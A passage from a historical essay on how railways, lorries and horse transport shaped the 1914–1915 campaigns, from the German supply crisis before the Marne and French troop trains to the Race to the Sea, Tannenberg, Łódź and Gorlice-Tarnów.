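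The lorries also wore out quickly. Drivers worked day and night, had accidents when they were tired, and could not get spare parts. Headquarters could often reach a convoy only by sending officers out to look for it. By 9 September, according to Petersen, nearly 60 per cent of the motor vehicles had broken down. At that rate, a corps 100 km from its railhead would have needed almost 130 lorries to keep 51 running.

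Fuel ran short as well. A lorry column could travel about 100 km before refilling, so it had to refuel during a 200 km round trip. *No Arrangements to Feed any Horses* describes how the army gave ammunition priority over everything else, including petrol, which left the ammunition lorries without fuel.

Van Creveld nonetheless credited the lorries with keeping the advance going. He argued that even on clear roads, the infantry would have marched faster than horse-drawn wagons could follow. Losing more than half the motor vehicles therefore probably threatened the advance more than losing a similar share of the wagons would have. The advance is also an imperfect test of how far horses could supply an army, because without lorries the right wing might have halted well short of the Marne.

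### Did supply failure lose the Marne?

The strongest form of the claim about railheads is that the Germans lost the battle because their supplies ran out. Stahel comes close to saying this. He argues that before the battle began, the offensive had already passed its culminating point, after which the defender is stronger. He describes underfed, exhausted horses taking a week to travel to the railhead and back, and armies running disastrously short of ammunition.

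A week is an optimistic estimate for a 200 km round trip. It requires almost 29 km a day, but supply wagons normally managed 20 km, and weak horses could not have kept up the faster pace for long. Either many trips took longer, or the army was driving its horses to death to save time. Van Creveld says it did work horses to death, so Stahel's account of the transport is believable.

The real disagreement between van Creveld and Petersen is about ammunition. *Supplying War* concludes that enough of it reached the front and that no German unit lost an engagement for want of supplies. But an army can be badly short of shells without losing an engagement because of it. Its gunners may fire less than they would like, or its commanders may turn down an attack because they doubt that more shells will come. Petersen notes that the high command controlled the ammunition stocks centrally and was at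 times unwilling to release them as they shrank. A battery restricted in this way still has enough shells to avoid losing its position, but it gives the infantry less help.

Neither historian could settle the matter with figures. Van Creveld noted that nobody knows how much ammunition the armies used at particular times and places, and Book and Sword points out that his book is not a quantitative study. A bombing raid in 1945 destroyed nearly all the German war diaries and orders, although historians later found about 3,000 surviving files in East Germany. Van Creveld found no unit that was beaten for lack of shells, but the gaps in the records make this weaker evidence.

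Stahel also points out that German writers after the war did not criticise the planning of supply. Many of them had served on the general staff and blamed Moltke for altering Schlieffen's plan. One was Wilhelm Groener, who had run the army's railway section in 1914. Officers like Groener had little reason to publicise supply failures that were partly their own, so their silence does not show that supply had gone well.

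Even so, van Creveld's conclusion fits the course of the campaign better. The First Army was still covering 18 km a day in the last week of its advance, and then fought for several days on the Marne. The Germans withdrew after the First Army turned to meet French troops attacking from the direction of Paris, which opened a gap between it and the Second Army. A shortage of shells may have made commanders more willing to retreat, but there is no evidence that it forced them to.

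The evidence that supply problems weakened the German armies is much stronger, and here Stahel and van Creveld agree. By early September the right wing had tired men and sick horses, most of its lorries had broken down, and some of its guns lagged behind. Men who had marched for three weeks would have been worn out however well they ate, so supply only partly explains their tiredness. The French had also retreated a long way, but towards working railways and full depots. If the two sides were closely matched on the Marne, even a moderate loss of German strength could have affected the result, though nobody can measure by how much.

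Van Creveld also thought that the advance would soon have stopped even if the Germans had won. The distance to the railheads, the lack of fodder and exhaustion would have prevented much of a pursuit. Engineers could have repaired the railways quickly only behind the First Army, and he saw no way to supply the armies further east. This judgement is counterfactual, but it rests on conditions that already existed on 5 September and that another 100 km of marching would have made worse.

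A victorious German army could have halted and waited for its trains. If the railhead had kept advancing at 13 to 17 km a day, it would have closed a gap of 100 to 160 km in six to twelve days, or longer if the French had blown the bridges over the Marne. The Germans could safely wait outside Paris in 1870 because France had almost no trained troops left. In 1914 even a beaten French army might have had working railways behind it, and a reserve corps could travel 400 km by train in three or four days.

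## French troop trains from Lorraine to the Marne and to Flanders

By 24 August 1914 Joffre had accepted that his offensive had failed and that the main danger lay to the north-west, where the German right wing was coming through Belgium. But two of his five armies stood in Lorraine and the Vosges, about 300 km from Paris, or fifteen days' march. The Germans at Mons were about 200 km from the city, so troops from the east could reach Paris in time only by train.

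### How France ran its railways in wartime

After the confusion of 1870, France set out in law who would command its railways in a war. *Du plan stratégique au plan de transport* (Lepage, 2012) describes the resulting system. A law of 1877 put all transport under the war minister in an emergency, and another of 1888 split the network between the minister, who controlled the lines of the interior, and the commander-in-chief, who controlled those in the zone of the armies. Officers and railway managers sat together on joint commissions at every level, from whole networks down to single stations. Army engineers ran trains by themselves only close to the front.

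In August ten lines carried the armies towards Germany. Each led to a regulating station, where a military and a technical commissioner sent incoming trains on to the places where the troops would get off. Officers on board learned their final destination only there. Every train had fifty wagons and ran at 30 km an hour. Because all the trains were made up the same way, any train could carry any unit. A line normally took 48 trains a day, one every half-hour. A corps filled between 60 and more than 100 trains, depending on whether it had two or three divisions.

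Lepage puts the total capacity of the German network at 720 trains a day, against 480 for the French. But these figures are for the rush to the frontier, and in September both sides needed to move troops from one end of the front to the other.

France had few lateral lines, and most of them lay far from the front. Its main lines ran outwards from Paris, so trains crossing from one company's network to another crowded onto the ring lines around the capital. The army's most impressive pre-war work was on the line from Paris towards Lorraine, where engineers had laid four tracks east of Vitry-le-François so that two corps could travel side by side. By 5 September the armies were fighting around Vitry, so trains from Lorraine had to pass further south. The distance of the lateral lines from the front had looked inconvenient before the war, but it now kept them out of the Germans' reach.

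Planners had allowed no changes to the timetable once the concentration began, but moving troops during a campaign required a more flexible system. In September, according to *Dans les embarras de Rouen* (Lepage, 2014), the staff switched to one it had studied before the war, which put speed first and altered the routes as the situation changed. The retreat had also enlarged the zone under Joffre's control, until its boundary ran from Le Havre through Tours and Nevers to Belfort. He could therefore reroute trains across half of France without asking the minister.

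The system did not always run smoothly. The northern network had not prepared for an invasion, and it lost thousands of wagons and left 12,000 staff behind in its disorderly retreat. British officers, who knew little about railways, sometimes tried to take charge of stations. One major drew his revolver to make a signalman hold back a train of wounded men, and hit him with an iron-tipped cane to hurry him up. But the French had no blockages like those of 1870.

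### The troops that moved

Joffre used the first transfers to build a new army, the Sixth, under Michel-Joseph Maunoury. It had nine infantry and two cavalry divisions, many of them from Alsace and Lorraine. VII Corps, which had fought around Mulhouse in Alsace, arrived in the last days of August. By 5 September the army stood north-east of Paris, beyond the western end of the German line.

IV Corps followed from the Third Army, near Verdun. It began to leave on 2 September, reportedly filled 109 trains, and had assembled near Paris by the 6th. At 40 trains a day, a 300 km move should have taken a little over three days, and this one took only slightly longer. Marching the 220 km from Verdun to Paris would have taken eleven days, and the corps would have arrived after the battle.

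A corps moving from further east took longer, usually five or six days. The extra time probably went on pulling troops out of the line and collecting trains, since the extra distance added only a few hours.

By 10 September trains had brought twenty infantry and three cavalry divisions from the German border to the French centre and left. At 30 to 50 trains per division, the infantry alone needed 600 to 1,000 trains in about two weeks, or roughly 40 to 70 a day. Two good lines could carry that many. Traffic was well below that of the August concentration, so the hard part was organising the moves during a retreat.

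The figures below, which come from the historians Hew Strachan and Holger Herwig, show how far the balance had shifted.

| Measure | German | French and British |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions west of Verdun, about 10 September | 44 | 56 |
| Men between Paris and Verdun, 6 September | 750,000 | 1,080,000 |
| Guns between Paris and Verdun, 6 September | 3,300 | 3,000 |
| Battalions of the German First Army and its opponents | 128 | 191 |
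| Battalions of the German Second and Third Armies and their opponents | 134 | 268 |

On 23 August the Germans had the advantage on their right wing, where they faced 17.5 French divisions. By 6 September they faced 41. Trains from the east brought some of the additional divisions. Others came from the interior or from overseas, and some armies fell back into positions facing the German right.

Joffre could move so many men from the east by train only because those who stayed behind held their ground without them. The Second Army had dug in on the heights outside Nancy, and from 4 September it withstood a heavy German attack there while giving up troops to other armies. On 6 September its commander, Noël de Castelnau, considered abandoning the city, and Joffre told him to stay.

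### The taxis

The most famous troop movement of the battle was by road, in Paris taxis that Joseph Gallieni, the city's military governor, requisitioned to take reinforcements to the Sixth Army. According to the Musée de l'Armée in Paris, 630 taxis each carried four or five soldiers of the 103rd and 104th infantry regiments to the area around Nanteuil-le-Haudouin, about 50 km from the city.

If each taxi made one trip with soldiers, the fleet carried about 2,500 to 3,150 men, or about 2 per cent of an army of 150,000. Three troop trains carrying a battalion each could have moved them. The two regiments belonged to the 7th Division of IV Corps and had reached the Paris region by rail from the other side of the country. Most of the division's men also travelled the last stage to the front by train.

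Gallieni later wrote that people had somewhat exaggerated the taxis' importance, and Porte calls the episode largely anecdotal. But it shows on a small scale how an army could use motor vehicles to carry troops over the final stretch beyond the station, which otherwise took two or three days to march.

### Why the Germans in Lorraine did not follow

Germany also had two armies in the east, the Sixth and Seventh, facing the troops that Joffre was thinning out. Moltke could in principle have moved part of them to his right wing, but he let them attack instead, hoping to break through near Nancy and surround the French from both sides. The attacks went on until 12 September. They were also meant to keep French troops in Lorraine, but more than four French corps left while the two German armies stayed.

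Even if Moltke had wanted to move German troops from Lorraine to the right wing, the railways would have made it slow. The most direct lines passed through territory the Germans had just conquered, where bridges and tunnels were damaged. The French fortress of Maubeuge blocked the main line from Liège and Namur towards Paris until it surrendered on 7 September. Other trains had to go round through central Belgium, on tracks that already supplied several armies.

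The journey would also have ended far from the battlefield, because in early September the German right wing was 100 to 160 km ahead of its railheads. Even if a German corps from Lorraine had travelled as fast as a French one, taking 3.4 days by rail, it would then have had to march for another five to eight days. To fight on the Marne on 6 September, it would have had to start loading between 25 and 29 August, when the Germans were winning almost everywhere and had little reason to think that their right wing needed help.

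The assumption of 3.4 days is generous. It requires forty troop trains a day, whereas each German army was supplied by about six trains a day. The troop and supply trains would have competed for the same few lines. Part of the Seventh Army eventually made the journey and was in position on the river Aisne by 14 September, five days after the retreat had begun.

Moltke's choice and the state of the railways therefore both kept his troops in Lorraine. His choice mattered more until the end of August, because an order could still have taken effect in time. After that, no order could have brought a corps from Lorraine to the battle before it was decided.

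### Why the Germans retreated

The Germans left the Marne before anyone had clearly beaten them. On 5 September the French Sixth Army, advancing east from Paris, ran into a German corps guarding the flank of Kluck's First Army, which had already crossed the Marne further east. By 8 September Kluck had brought his whole army back north of the river to fight the Sixth Army. This opened a gap of about 50 km between his army and Bülow's Second Army.

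The British and the French Fifth Army advanced slowly into the gap. The British took three days to cover 40 km, even though they far outnumbered the Germans in front of them. The advance still alarmed Bülow, who pulled back his right wing, which widened the gap.

Moltke was in Luxembourg, with poor telephone and telegraph links to his armies. On 8 September he sent a staff officer, Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, to tour the front by car with spoken instructions. That evening Bülow told Hentsch that his right flank was close to collapse, and the two agreed that a general retreat would be necessary if the Allies crossed the Marne in force. They crossed the next morning, and Bülow ordered his army back. Hentsch then drove to the First Army and told its chief of staff to retreat as well. Kluck's men were then breaking through the Sixth Army's northern flank, and many German officers thought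 the order had thrown away a victory.

Accounts that blame the gap, Hentsch or bad communications explain how the Germans decided to retreat. They are compatible with the railway explanation, because Kluck opened the gap to fight an army that had come largely by train. With better communications, he and Bülow might have closed it in time, or Moltke might have told them to hold on, but the Second and Third Armies together would still have been fighting twice their number of battalions.

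Kluck's success on 9 September limits how much credit the trains can take for the outcome. They brought the Sixth Army to the right place, but it was losing to him there. The army helped by holding Kluck's attention for four days while other troops, who had retreated from Belgium on foot, marched into the gap he had left.

Exhaustion is harder to weigh, since both sides had marched for weeks. Le Gall (2023), in *Marne, Battles of the*, notes that the Germans were short of food and ammunition, but also that the French had learned to fight differently. The 47th Infantry Regiment, which had charged across open ground at Charleroi in August, dug trenches and fought from them two weeks later. An explanation based only on German weakness, or only on French reinforcements, leaves out this change.

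### The two corps sent east

Moltke had also weakened the right wing. In late August he took the Guard Reserve Corps from Bülow's army and XI Corps from the Third Army, and sent them with a cavalry division to East Prussia, which the Russians had invaded. They arrived after the Germans there had won the Battle of Tannenberg.

If both corps had stayed, the Germans would still have been outnumbered west of Verdun, with about 48 divisions against 56. But numbers at the weak point matter more here than numbers along the whole front, and the Guard Reserve Corps had belonged to the army whose right flank gave way. The British and the Fifth Army advanced so cautiously that a single corps in the gap could have delayed them by several days. Of all the rival explanations, this one most reduces the importance of the French trains.

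The decline in Bülow's own army supports this. It shrank from 260,000 men at the start of the war to 154,000 in September. Casualties and sickness in the campaign account for somewhat more than 26,000 of the reduction. Most of the other men had gone to East Prussia or to the siege of Maubeuge.

However, the two corps would have had to march as far as the rest of the right wing and live on the same overstretched supplies, so they would have reached the Marne in poor condition. Moltke also thought the campaign in France was nearly won when he sent them away, and he might have used them elsewhere if they had stayed. In any case, he could send troops away from the right wing more easily than he could bring them to it. Once the two corps had marched back to Germany's own railways, they had undamaged track almost all the way to East Prussia.

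### If the trains had not run

Taking twenty divisions of about 15,000 men each away from the Allied total leaves roughly 780,000 men between Paris and Verdun, facing 750,000 Germans. This calculation slightly overstates the effect, because some of the twenty had not arrived by 6 September. But it assumes that the Germans would have fought in the same positions. Without a Sixth Army near Paris, Kluck would have had no reason to turn back across the Marne, and the gap would not have opened when and where it did.

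Joffre is unlikely to have attacked with even numbers and an open flank. He would probably have kept retreating, behind the Seine if necessary, while the Germans moved still further from their railheads. The German advance might then have stopped by itself some way south of the Marne, as van Creveld thought it would have done even if the Germans had won.

In such a retreat, however, France might have lost Paris, the centre of its railway network. After the Germans had overrun the north, the main eastern, south-eastern and south-western networks connected only on the ring line round the capital. Without it, Joffre could still have moved troops by longer routes further south, but far fewer. The trains therefore probably determined where and when the invasion stopped, though it is less certain that France would have lost the war without them.

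Perris (1920), who had reported on the war from French headquarters, called the battle "negatively decisive" in *The Battle of the Marne*, because it held up the invasion long enough for the Allies to match the Germans' strength. The modern figures suggest that the Allies had already overtaken the Germans in strength by the time they attacked, and that the trains were a large part of the reason.

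### The Race to the Sea

The Germans withdrew about 65 km to high ground north of the Aisne and dug in. When French attacks on these positions failed on 15 and 16 September, Joffre turned to the open country further west and north. The German line ended near Noyon, and an army that got round the end could threaten the German supply lines. The Germans saw the same chance to get round the French. Historians call the month that followed the Race to the Sea, though neither army was trying to reach the sea. Each side tried to get round the other's northern flank, and the front grew until it reached the coast.

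Erich von Falkenhayn replaced Moltke on 14 September. Groener, the head of the railway section, proposed another withdrawal to give the army time to regroup and bring its forces from Lorraine round to the right. Falkenhayn agreed on the 15th, but changed his mind when another staff officer reported that the French were too tired to attack and that more retreats would damage morale. He held his position and had to move his troops while the French were already attacking.

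Each attempt to get round the flank ended in a similar way:

| Dates | Attempt | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 17–18 September | The French Sixth Army advances along the Oise to Noyon | A German corps that had arrived from Belgium by the 15th |
| 22–26 September | The French Second Army advances past Roye and reaches Péronne | One German corps already in place, another from Reims, and two from Lorraine |
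| 26–28 September | Two German corps advance towards Albert | French divisions already on the spot and two newly arrived corps |
| 1–6 October | The German Sixth Army tries to pass north of Arras | French X Corps, as it arrived |
| 6–8 October | German cavalry advances west from between Lens and Lille | The first troops of French XXI Corps |
| 12–21 October | British II Corps advances past La Bassée | German XIII Corps, which arrived on the 18th, and two more divisions |

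Drawing on a 1922 history by Joseph Le Hénaff and Henri Bornecque, Lepage counts 2,250 loaded trains on the French side between 11 September and 13 November, and more than 6,000 including the empty ones. The British army's move from the Aisne to Flanders took 278 of them. Two Indian divisions, with cavalry, came north from Marseille in another 202.

This averages about 35 loaded trains a day over 64 days, or 94 a day including empty trains. Writers sometimes quote a French peak of 200 trains a day. Four double-track lines could have carried that many on the busiest days, but it was well above the average.

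### The shorter way and the quicker way

Near Noyon, where the front turned from west to north, the Germans were inside the bend and had interior lines. Metz is about 225 km in a straight line from Saint-Quentin, which lay behind the new German flank. A French train from Nancy to Amiens by way of Paris had to cover about 400 km.

Damage to the railways cancelled the German advantage. Lepage writes that German troops had to make long detours through the Belgian network. The route from Metz to Saint-Quentin through Liège, Brussels and Cambrai is also about 400 km, even measured in straight lines between the cities. Despite their interior position, German troops who came from Lorraine that way therefore had no shorter a journey than the French, and their trains ran on hastily repaired track.

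The French had the better lines, but those in the north were also damaged, because French engineers had blown up bridges during the retreat. At Poix, on the line from Rouen to Amiens, they destroyed six of the viaduct's twelve arches. They also destroyed the bridge at Creil and a viaduct near it, which closed the main line from Paris to Lille. For a time only one route was left between Paris and the area south of Amiens.

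The Germans knew how much depended on railway junctions. On the night of 17 September, a party of twelve drove through the French lines in three cars, one loaded with explosives, to blow up the railway bridge at Oissel, near Rouen. Two important lines met at Oissel, and most traffic from the south passed through it. The party killed a gendarme at a roadblock before a French patrol caught up with them. In early October, the German cavalry had orders to reach Abbeville and cut the railways running south from the Channel coast, but never got there.

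The French still moved troops faster by rail, but only by one or two days. A French corps needed five or six days to reach the left flank. The German Sixth Army began leaving Lorraine on 17 September, and its first corps were fighting near Péronne a week later, on the 24th. As in the American transfers of 1863, better track more than made up for a longer route, though this time the lead was narrow.

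### Why the French could not turn the flank

A lead of one or two days, or 20 to 40 km of marching, was not enough for the French to get round the end of the German line. They had to get off their trains behind a safe part of the front and cover the rest on foot, like the Germans on the Marne. Their cavalry was worn out and bad weather grounded their aircraft, so commanders often did not know where the German line ended.

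As well as bringing troops by train from Lorraine, the Germans could take them from quiet parts of the Aisne front, because they were inside the bend. Reims is about 100 km from Roye, or five days' march, so a German corps from there could reach the flank about as fast as a French corps could come from Lorraine by train. German troops from Belgium had even less distance to cover. The Germans' interior lines still helped them over short distances, although railway damage had spoiled that advantage for long journeys.

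Blocking an advance was also easier than getting round a flank, because the first trainloads of a corps could hold a village or a river crossing, while a flank attack needed the whole corps. Falkenhayn planned to assemble his Sixth Army near Amiens and strike towards the coast with all of it, but when the French attacked, he had to put two of its corps into the line as soon as they arrived. Joffre often had to do the same with his own corps. Louis de Maud'huy, sent to Arras to get round the Germans, ended up defending the town.

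A rough calculation suggests that each side needed little rail capacity to keep pace with the other. The front extended about 170 km from Noyon to the coast in 32 days, or a little over 5 km a day. At the start of October, eight French corps held about 100 km of front, some 12 km each. At that density, each side had to add about one corps every two or three days. A single line carrying 48 trains a day could bring a corps, which needed 109 trains, in 2.3 days. The damaged German lines probably carried fewer trains, but the Germans could make up the difference with troops who marched.

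On some days the line was much thinner than these averages, and either side might have broken through with better information. Both sides watched for such moments. An army that sent its orders by radio in plain language or simple codes had difficulty surprising its enemy. The French learned from intercepted wireless messages that a German army was moving west, and the British learned of eight large attacks in advance the same way.

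Le Hénaff, who directed the military railways at French headquarters from that autumn, later wrote that France would have lost Calais and Dunkirk without the line from Paris to Boulogne. He had reason to praise the railwaymen he had commanded, but the map supports much of his claim. The British and French corps that filled the front from Arras to Ypres could not have arrived in time without the railways behind it.

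The Belgians closed the last gap by flooding it. Their army had retreated westwards from Antwerp, and by 15 October it held a line along the river Yser, from Diksmuide to the sea. When the Germans attacked and began to cross the river, a French division came to help, but the Belgian commander was still ready to retreat. At the end of October the Belgians opened the sluice gates at Nieuwpoort and flooded the ground between the river and a railway embankment, which served as the dam.

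## German and Russian railways in East Prussia and Poland, 1914 to 1915

On the Eastern Front, armies fought over much longer distances with far fewer railways than in the west. At the start of 1914, Germany had 11.8 km of main railway for every 100 square kilometres, France had 9.6 and European Russia had 1.1, according to Karajew (1966), *Problemy transportowe z okresu wojny 1914-1918 r*, the Polish edition of a 1941 Soviet study. Kearsey (1932), in *A Study of the Strategy and Tactics of the East Prussian Campaign*, counts three Russian lines leading to East Prussia, Germany's easternmost province, but none running along the Russian side of the frontier. Russian troops could therefore reach the border by train but could not easily move along it, while the Germans had a whole network on their side.

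The difference in gauge that Van Evera pointed to was also a real obstacle for both sides in the east. Gauge, the distance between the rails, was 1,435 mm in Germany and 1,524 mm on most Russian lines. Russian trains therefore had to stop at the border, and Russian troops could use Prussian track only with captured locomotives and wagons, as Cliffipedia's *Battle of Tannenberg* explains. German trains could not run on Russian track either, but German engineers could narrow a Russian line by moving one rail 89 mm inwards and spiking it down again.

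### Tannenberg, August 1914

While its main forces attacked France, Germany left the Eighth Army, about 200,000 men, to hold East Prussia. Two Russian armies invaded, Paul von Rennenkampf's First Army from the east and Alexander Samsonov's Second Army from the south, with the Masurian Lakes between them. On 20 August the Germans attacked Rennenkampf at Gumbinnen and failed. Their commander proposed to abandon the province, so Moltke replaced him with Paul von Hindenburg, a retired general, and made Erich Ludendorff Hindenburg's chief of staff.

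Hermann von François's I Corps had fought at the northern end of the line at Gumbinnen. According to *Ludendorff's Own Story*, the previous command had already arranged to send it south by train. Ludendorff changed only its destination, to a point near Deutsch-Eylau, closer to the single German corps holding off Samsonov. The corps boarded its trains west of Insterburg, about 185 km away in a straight line. Its first troops were getting off on 23 August, and the whole corps was ready to attack on the 27th. Marching would have taken more than nine days, and the corps would have arrived as the battle was ending.

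Ludendorff had wanted to attack sooner, but François refused to begin until he had his whole corps. The East Prussian rail network was dense, but its poor condition slowed the move.

Two other German corps marched about 115 km south from Rennenkampf's front and struck Samsonov's right wing on 26 August. The next day François broke through Samsonov's left wing at Usdau and pushed east behind the Russians. EBSCO's *Battle of Tannenberg (1914)* gives Russian losses of 122,000 prisoners and 500 guns, and German casualties of 15,000.

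Samsonov's men had walked into Prussia over sandy tracks, and their supplies had to follow by horse and cart. Niderost, a writer on military history, notes that Russia had mobilised so hastily that many units lacked field bakeries. A British attaché's diary, reproduced in Lost History's *An eye-witness account*, describes the Russian XV Corps as suffering from hunger and heavy losses after four days of battle. The corps was fighting only about 50 km from the Russian station at Mława. The German right wing in France kept going at two or three times that distance from its railheads, so how far an army could operate from its last station depended heavily on the roads, wagons and ovens it had beyond that point.

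The Germans also learned Russian plans from intercepted radio messages. One on 24 August gave them Samsonov's planned movements for the next few days. Ludendorff mentions this message, but Dupont, who had run French military intelligence, writes in *Le haut commandement allemand en 1914* that the Germans read Russian orders regularly. Ludendorff's own cipher officer told Dupont that they deciphered these orders by about eleven every night, and that Ludendorff then wrote his own orders. Good intelligence did not guarantee victory, however. Before Gumbinnen, the Germans had learned from Russian radio messages that Rennenkampf meant to halt on 20 August, but they attacked him that day and were beaten.

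Rennenkampf's slowness was at least as important. From 27 August only two German cavalry brigades faced him between the lakes and the river Pregel, and he was two or three days' march from the rear of the troops fighting Samsonov. Ludendorff admitted that if Rennenkampf had closed with them, "we should have been beaten." Part of the fault lay in Russia's pre-war planning. *The Russian Army and the Conduct of Operations in 1914* (Walsh, 2016) shows that the 1910 plan had assigned four armies to defend the East Prussian border. The 1912 plan used two and ordered them to attack, although difficult terrain and poor communications would make it hard for them to work together.

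Without trains, the Germans could still have hit Samsonov's right wing with the two corps that marched, but they could hardly have surrounded him. The intercepted messages and Rennenkampf's delay allowed them to turn away from Rennenkampf's army while they destroyed Samsonov's. If Rennenkampf had advanced quickly, moving François south would have weakened the rest of the Eighth Army against him.

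### A Russian move by rail

A sparse rail network could still help a defender if one line ran where it was needed. While the Germans were fighting at Tannenberg, an Austro-Hungarian army advanced from Galicia, Austria's north-eastern province, towards the Russian city of Lublin. It pushed back the Russian Fourth Army and drove into the gap between that army and the one next to it. Walsh considers this a greater danger to Russia than the defeat in East Prussia.

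The Russians sent two infantry corps, part of the Guard Corps and a cavalry corps to the Lublin area by rail. There they formed a new army, which attacked on 9 September. According to Karajew, this halted the Fourth Army's retreat and closed the gap. The Austrians soon retreated deep into Galicia. Joffre was also moving troops by rail for the battle on the Marne that week, on a far denser network.

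### The advance on Warsaw and the retreat

Germany now had to rescue its ally. It formed a new Ninth Army, mostly from troops in East Prussia, and moved it about 800 km to Upper Silesia, on the south-western border of Russian Poland. The move took 750 trains over twelve days, by Karajew's count. The army set out on 28 September, and by 12 October its left wing, under August von Mackensen, stood just south of Warsaw.

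The Germans were now the invaders, and they had left their good roads and railways behind. Even the main road from Cracow to Warsaw lay under a foot of mud. The army's wagons were too heavy for it, so Ludendorff borrowed light peasant carts from the Austrians. Engineers rebuilt bridges, converted Russian track and repaired a blocked tunnel on the line to Kielce. They opened the railway to Kielce, and later to Radom, considerably sooner than Ludendorff had expected. He insisted that operations did not suffer from supply problems, though marching 30 km or more a day must have been hard on the army's men and horses.

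A shortage of troops stopped the Germans at Warsaw. Fresh corps from Siberia were getting off trains in the city, and Mackensen's five divisions soon faced fourteen Russian ones. An order found on a Russian officer on 9 October revealed a plan to send more than thirty corps across the Vistula and round the German flank. Mackensen withdrew from Warsaw on the night of the 18th, and the whole army began to retreat on the 27th, after the Russians had beaten the Austrians further south. The Siberian troops had been travelling west since the start of the war, so the Russians had not rushed them to a threatened sector as Joffre had done with his corps. But they reached the battlefield by train, while the Germans had marched there.

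Ludendorff stockpiled explosives before the retreat in Poland because he had seen how quickly engineers could repair a railway that troops had only partly destroyed. In August, inexperienced German troops had demolished the station at Korschen in East Prussia less thoroughly than he expected before giving it up, and the Germans had it working again within 48 hours of recapturing it. In Poland his troops kept wanting to put off the demolitions, but he insisted that they destroy the railways, and they also blew up road bridges.

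He reckoned that a modern army could not operate more than 120 km from its railheads. He wrote that the Russian pursuit slowed and then halted at exactly that distance, even though the Germans had left large stores behind.

The figure is realistic, although the match is suspiciously neat and Ludendorff was praising his own work. A corps that needed 2,000 wagons at 100 km from its railhead would have needed 2,400 at 120 km, not counting the horses' fodder. Broken road bridges would have made the trip even longer. The halt was also temporary. The Russians had stopped by early November, but by the 10th the Germans saw signs that they were about to move again.

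### The counter-attack at Łódź

The Germans used the pause to move their army. Russian Poland bulged westwards into German territory, so the Germans were on exterior lines and had farther to travel. But they had good railways just behind the border, while the Russians had just lost the use of theirs. On 3 November Ludendorff decided to move much of the Ninth Army north to the Thorn area, where it could strike the Russians in the flank. Part of the army stood at Częstochowa, about 245 km from Thorn in a straight line, or twelve days' march.

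WWI Today dates the Ninth Army's move to 4–10 November. Karajew's figure of about 800 trains in ten days may include troops from other areas. Two of the corps came from the Eighth Army in East Prussia, and another marched to its new position. The Austrians brought four infantry divisions by rail from the Carpathians to fill part of the gap the Ninth Army left.

On 11 November Mackensen attacked with about five and a half corps and surprised the Russians. His troops drove back the Russian First Army and almost surrounded the Second at Łódź. By then, however, the leading German troops were some 150 km from Thorn, and the Russians could reach Łódź on foot. History of War's *Battle of Lodz, 11-25 November 1914* describes a relief march of 70 miles (113 km) in 48 hours, almost three times the normal pace. Other Russian troops advanced from the direction of Warsaw and cut off a German corps and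 a Guard division, which had to fight their way out.

The Russians held Łódź until they evacuated it on 6 December, and they gave up their invasion of Silesia. The Germans were defending Silesia, and their railways let them choose where to fight. They used that advantage to attack, but it faded as they marched away from their trains, much as it had for the French north of Noyon in September.

### The breakthrough at Gorlice, May 1915

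Six months later the Germans and Austrians broke through the Russian front completely, in an offensive that began on 2 May 1915 between the towns of Gorlice and Tarnów, east of Cracow. Falkenhayn had asked Groener on 31 March to study the area's railways, two weeks before he asked the Kaiser for permission to attack. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Offensive Gorlice-Tarnów*, the planners chose this sector because its railways could bring in troops and equipment quickly and because a river and a mountain range protected the flanks. Trains brought eight of the force's eighteen divisions from the Western Front.

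The Russians were not ready for the scale of the bombardment that followed. According to *The reasons for the successful breakthrough at Gorlice* (Centek and Kułacz, 2018), the German Eleventh Army had 624 guns, 158 of them heavy, on a front of 32 km. Including the Austrian armies on either side, the attackers had 1,221 guns. The Russians had 675, only three of them heavy, and each Russian gun could fire only eight shells a day. The Eleventh Army stockpiled at least 1,000 shells for each battery of field guns. With four to six guns in a battery, that was about 165 to 250 shells per gun, as many as a Russian gun could fire in three weeks to a month.

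The attackers also kept reserves close behind the front. Each unit had orders to push on without waiting for its neighbours, using its own reserves to keep moving, according to Defence-in-Depth's *Forgotten Battles Gorlice Tarnow May June 1915* (2015). Two fresh German divisions joined the advance on 5 and 6 May. In five days of fighting, the Russian 31st Division shrank from about 15,000 men to 1,500.

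Centek and Kułacz argue that a dense railway network usually let the armies in France check such an attack with reinforcements, and that Galicia had too few railways and paved roads for this. They are probably right about the weeks after the breakthrough, but railways mattered less in the first few days. The Russians had noticed fresh troops opposite them by 27 April and identified German patrols on the 28th. They had a corps in reserve, the III Caucasian, but did not move it closer to the front. When the attack came, they used it to counter-attack a much stronger enemy instead of holding a line further back. Better railways would not have changed these decisions or made up for the shortage of shells.

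### Reserves that came too late

Once the Russians were retreating, the poor railways did more harm. Weapons and Warfare reports that the Russians took about a month to assemble one army in May 1915, and that in 1916 they needed 23 days to transfer one corps of two divisions. A French corps had crossed from Lorraine to the left flank in five or six days. The Russian delays were also partly due to commanders of quiet sectors, who were reluctant to give up troops.

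The Russians spread their men along the front because they could not count on moving reserves quickly. Karajew, too, thinks weak railways led them to keep large local reserves in each sector. This gave every sector some protection but left few troops free to go where the Germans had broken through. The front was so long that neither side could hold it as densely as the armies in France held theirs.

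### How the attackers outran their railways for 450 km

Over the following months, the Germans and Austrians drove the Russians back nearly 450 km. In mid-August, German railway construction was still 125 km short of the front, according to 1914-1918-online. This seems at first to contradict the claim about railheads, since the attackers had advanced almost four times as far as Ludendorff thought an army could operate from its trains.

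The pace of the advance suggests a different reading. If the attackers covered the full 450 km by mid-August, they averaged a little over 4 km a day for fifteen weeks. If their railhead started close behind the front in May, it advanced about 325 km in the same time, or about 3 km a day.

| Advance | Pace of the troops | Pace of the railhead | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman to Atlanta, 1864 | About 3 km a day | About the same | Almost none |
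| German First Army to the Marne, 1914 | 21 km a day | 13–17 km a day | 100–160 km |
| Gorlice to mid-August 1915 | About 4 km a day | About 3 km a day | 125 km |

These are rough figures, and if the Russians did not complete the 450 km retreat until later, both paces for 1915 were slower. But they show that most of the advance took place over ground the railway had already reached. The remaining gap was very close to Ludendorff's 120 km. His limit applied to the distance from the latest railhead, which the attackers could keep moving forward as long as the Russians did not stop them.

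This slowed the advance. At 20 km a day, troops could have marched 450 km in 23 days, but the attackers took more than three months. They took seven weeks to reach Lemberg, about 200 km from Gorlice. Russian resistance caused some of the delay, so the railways cannot explain all of it.

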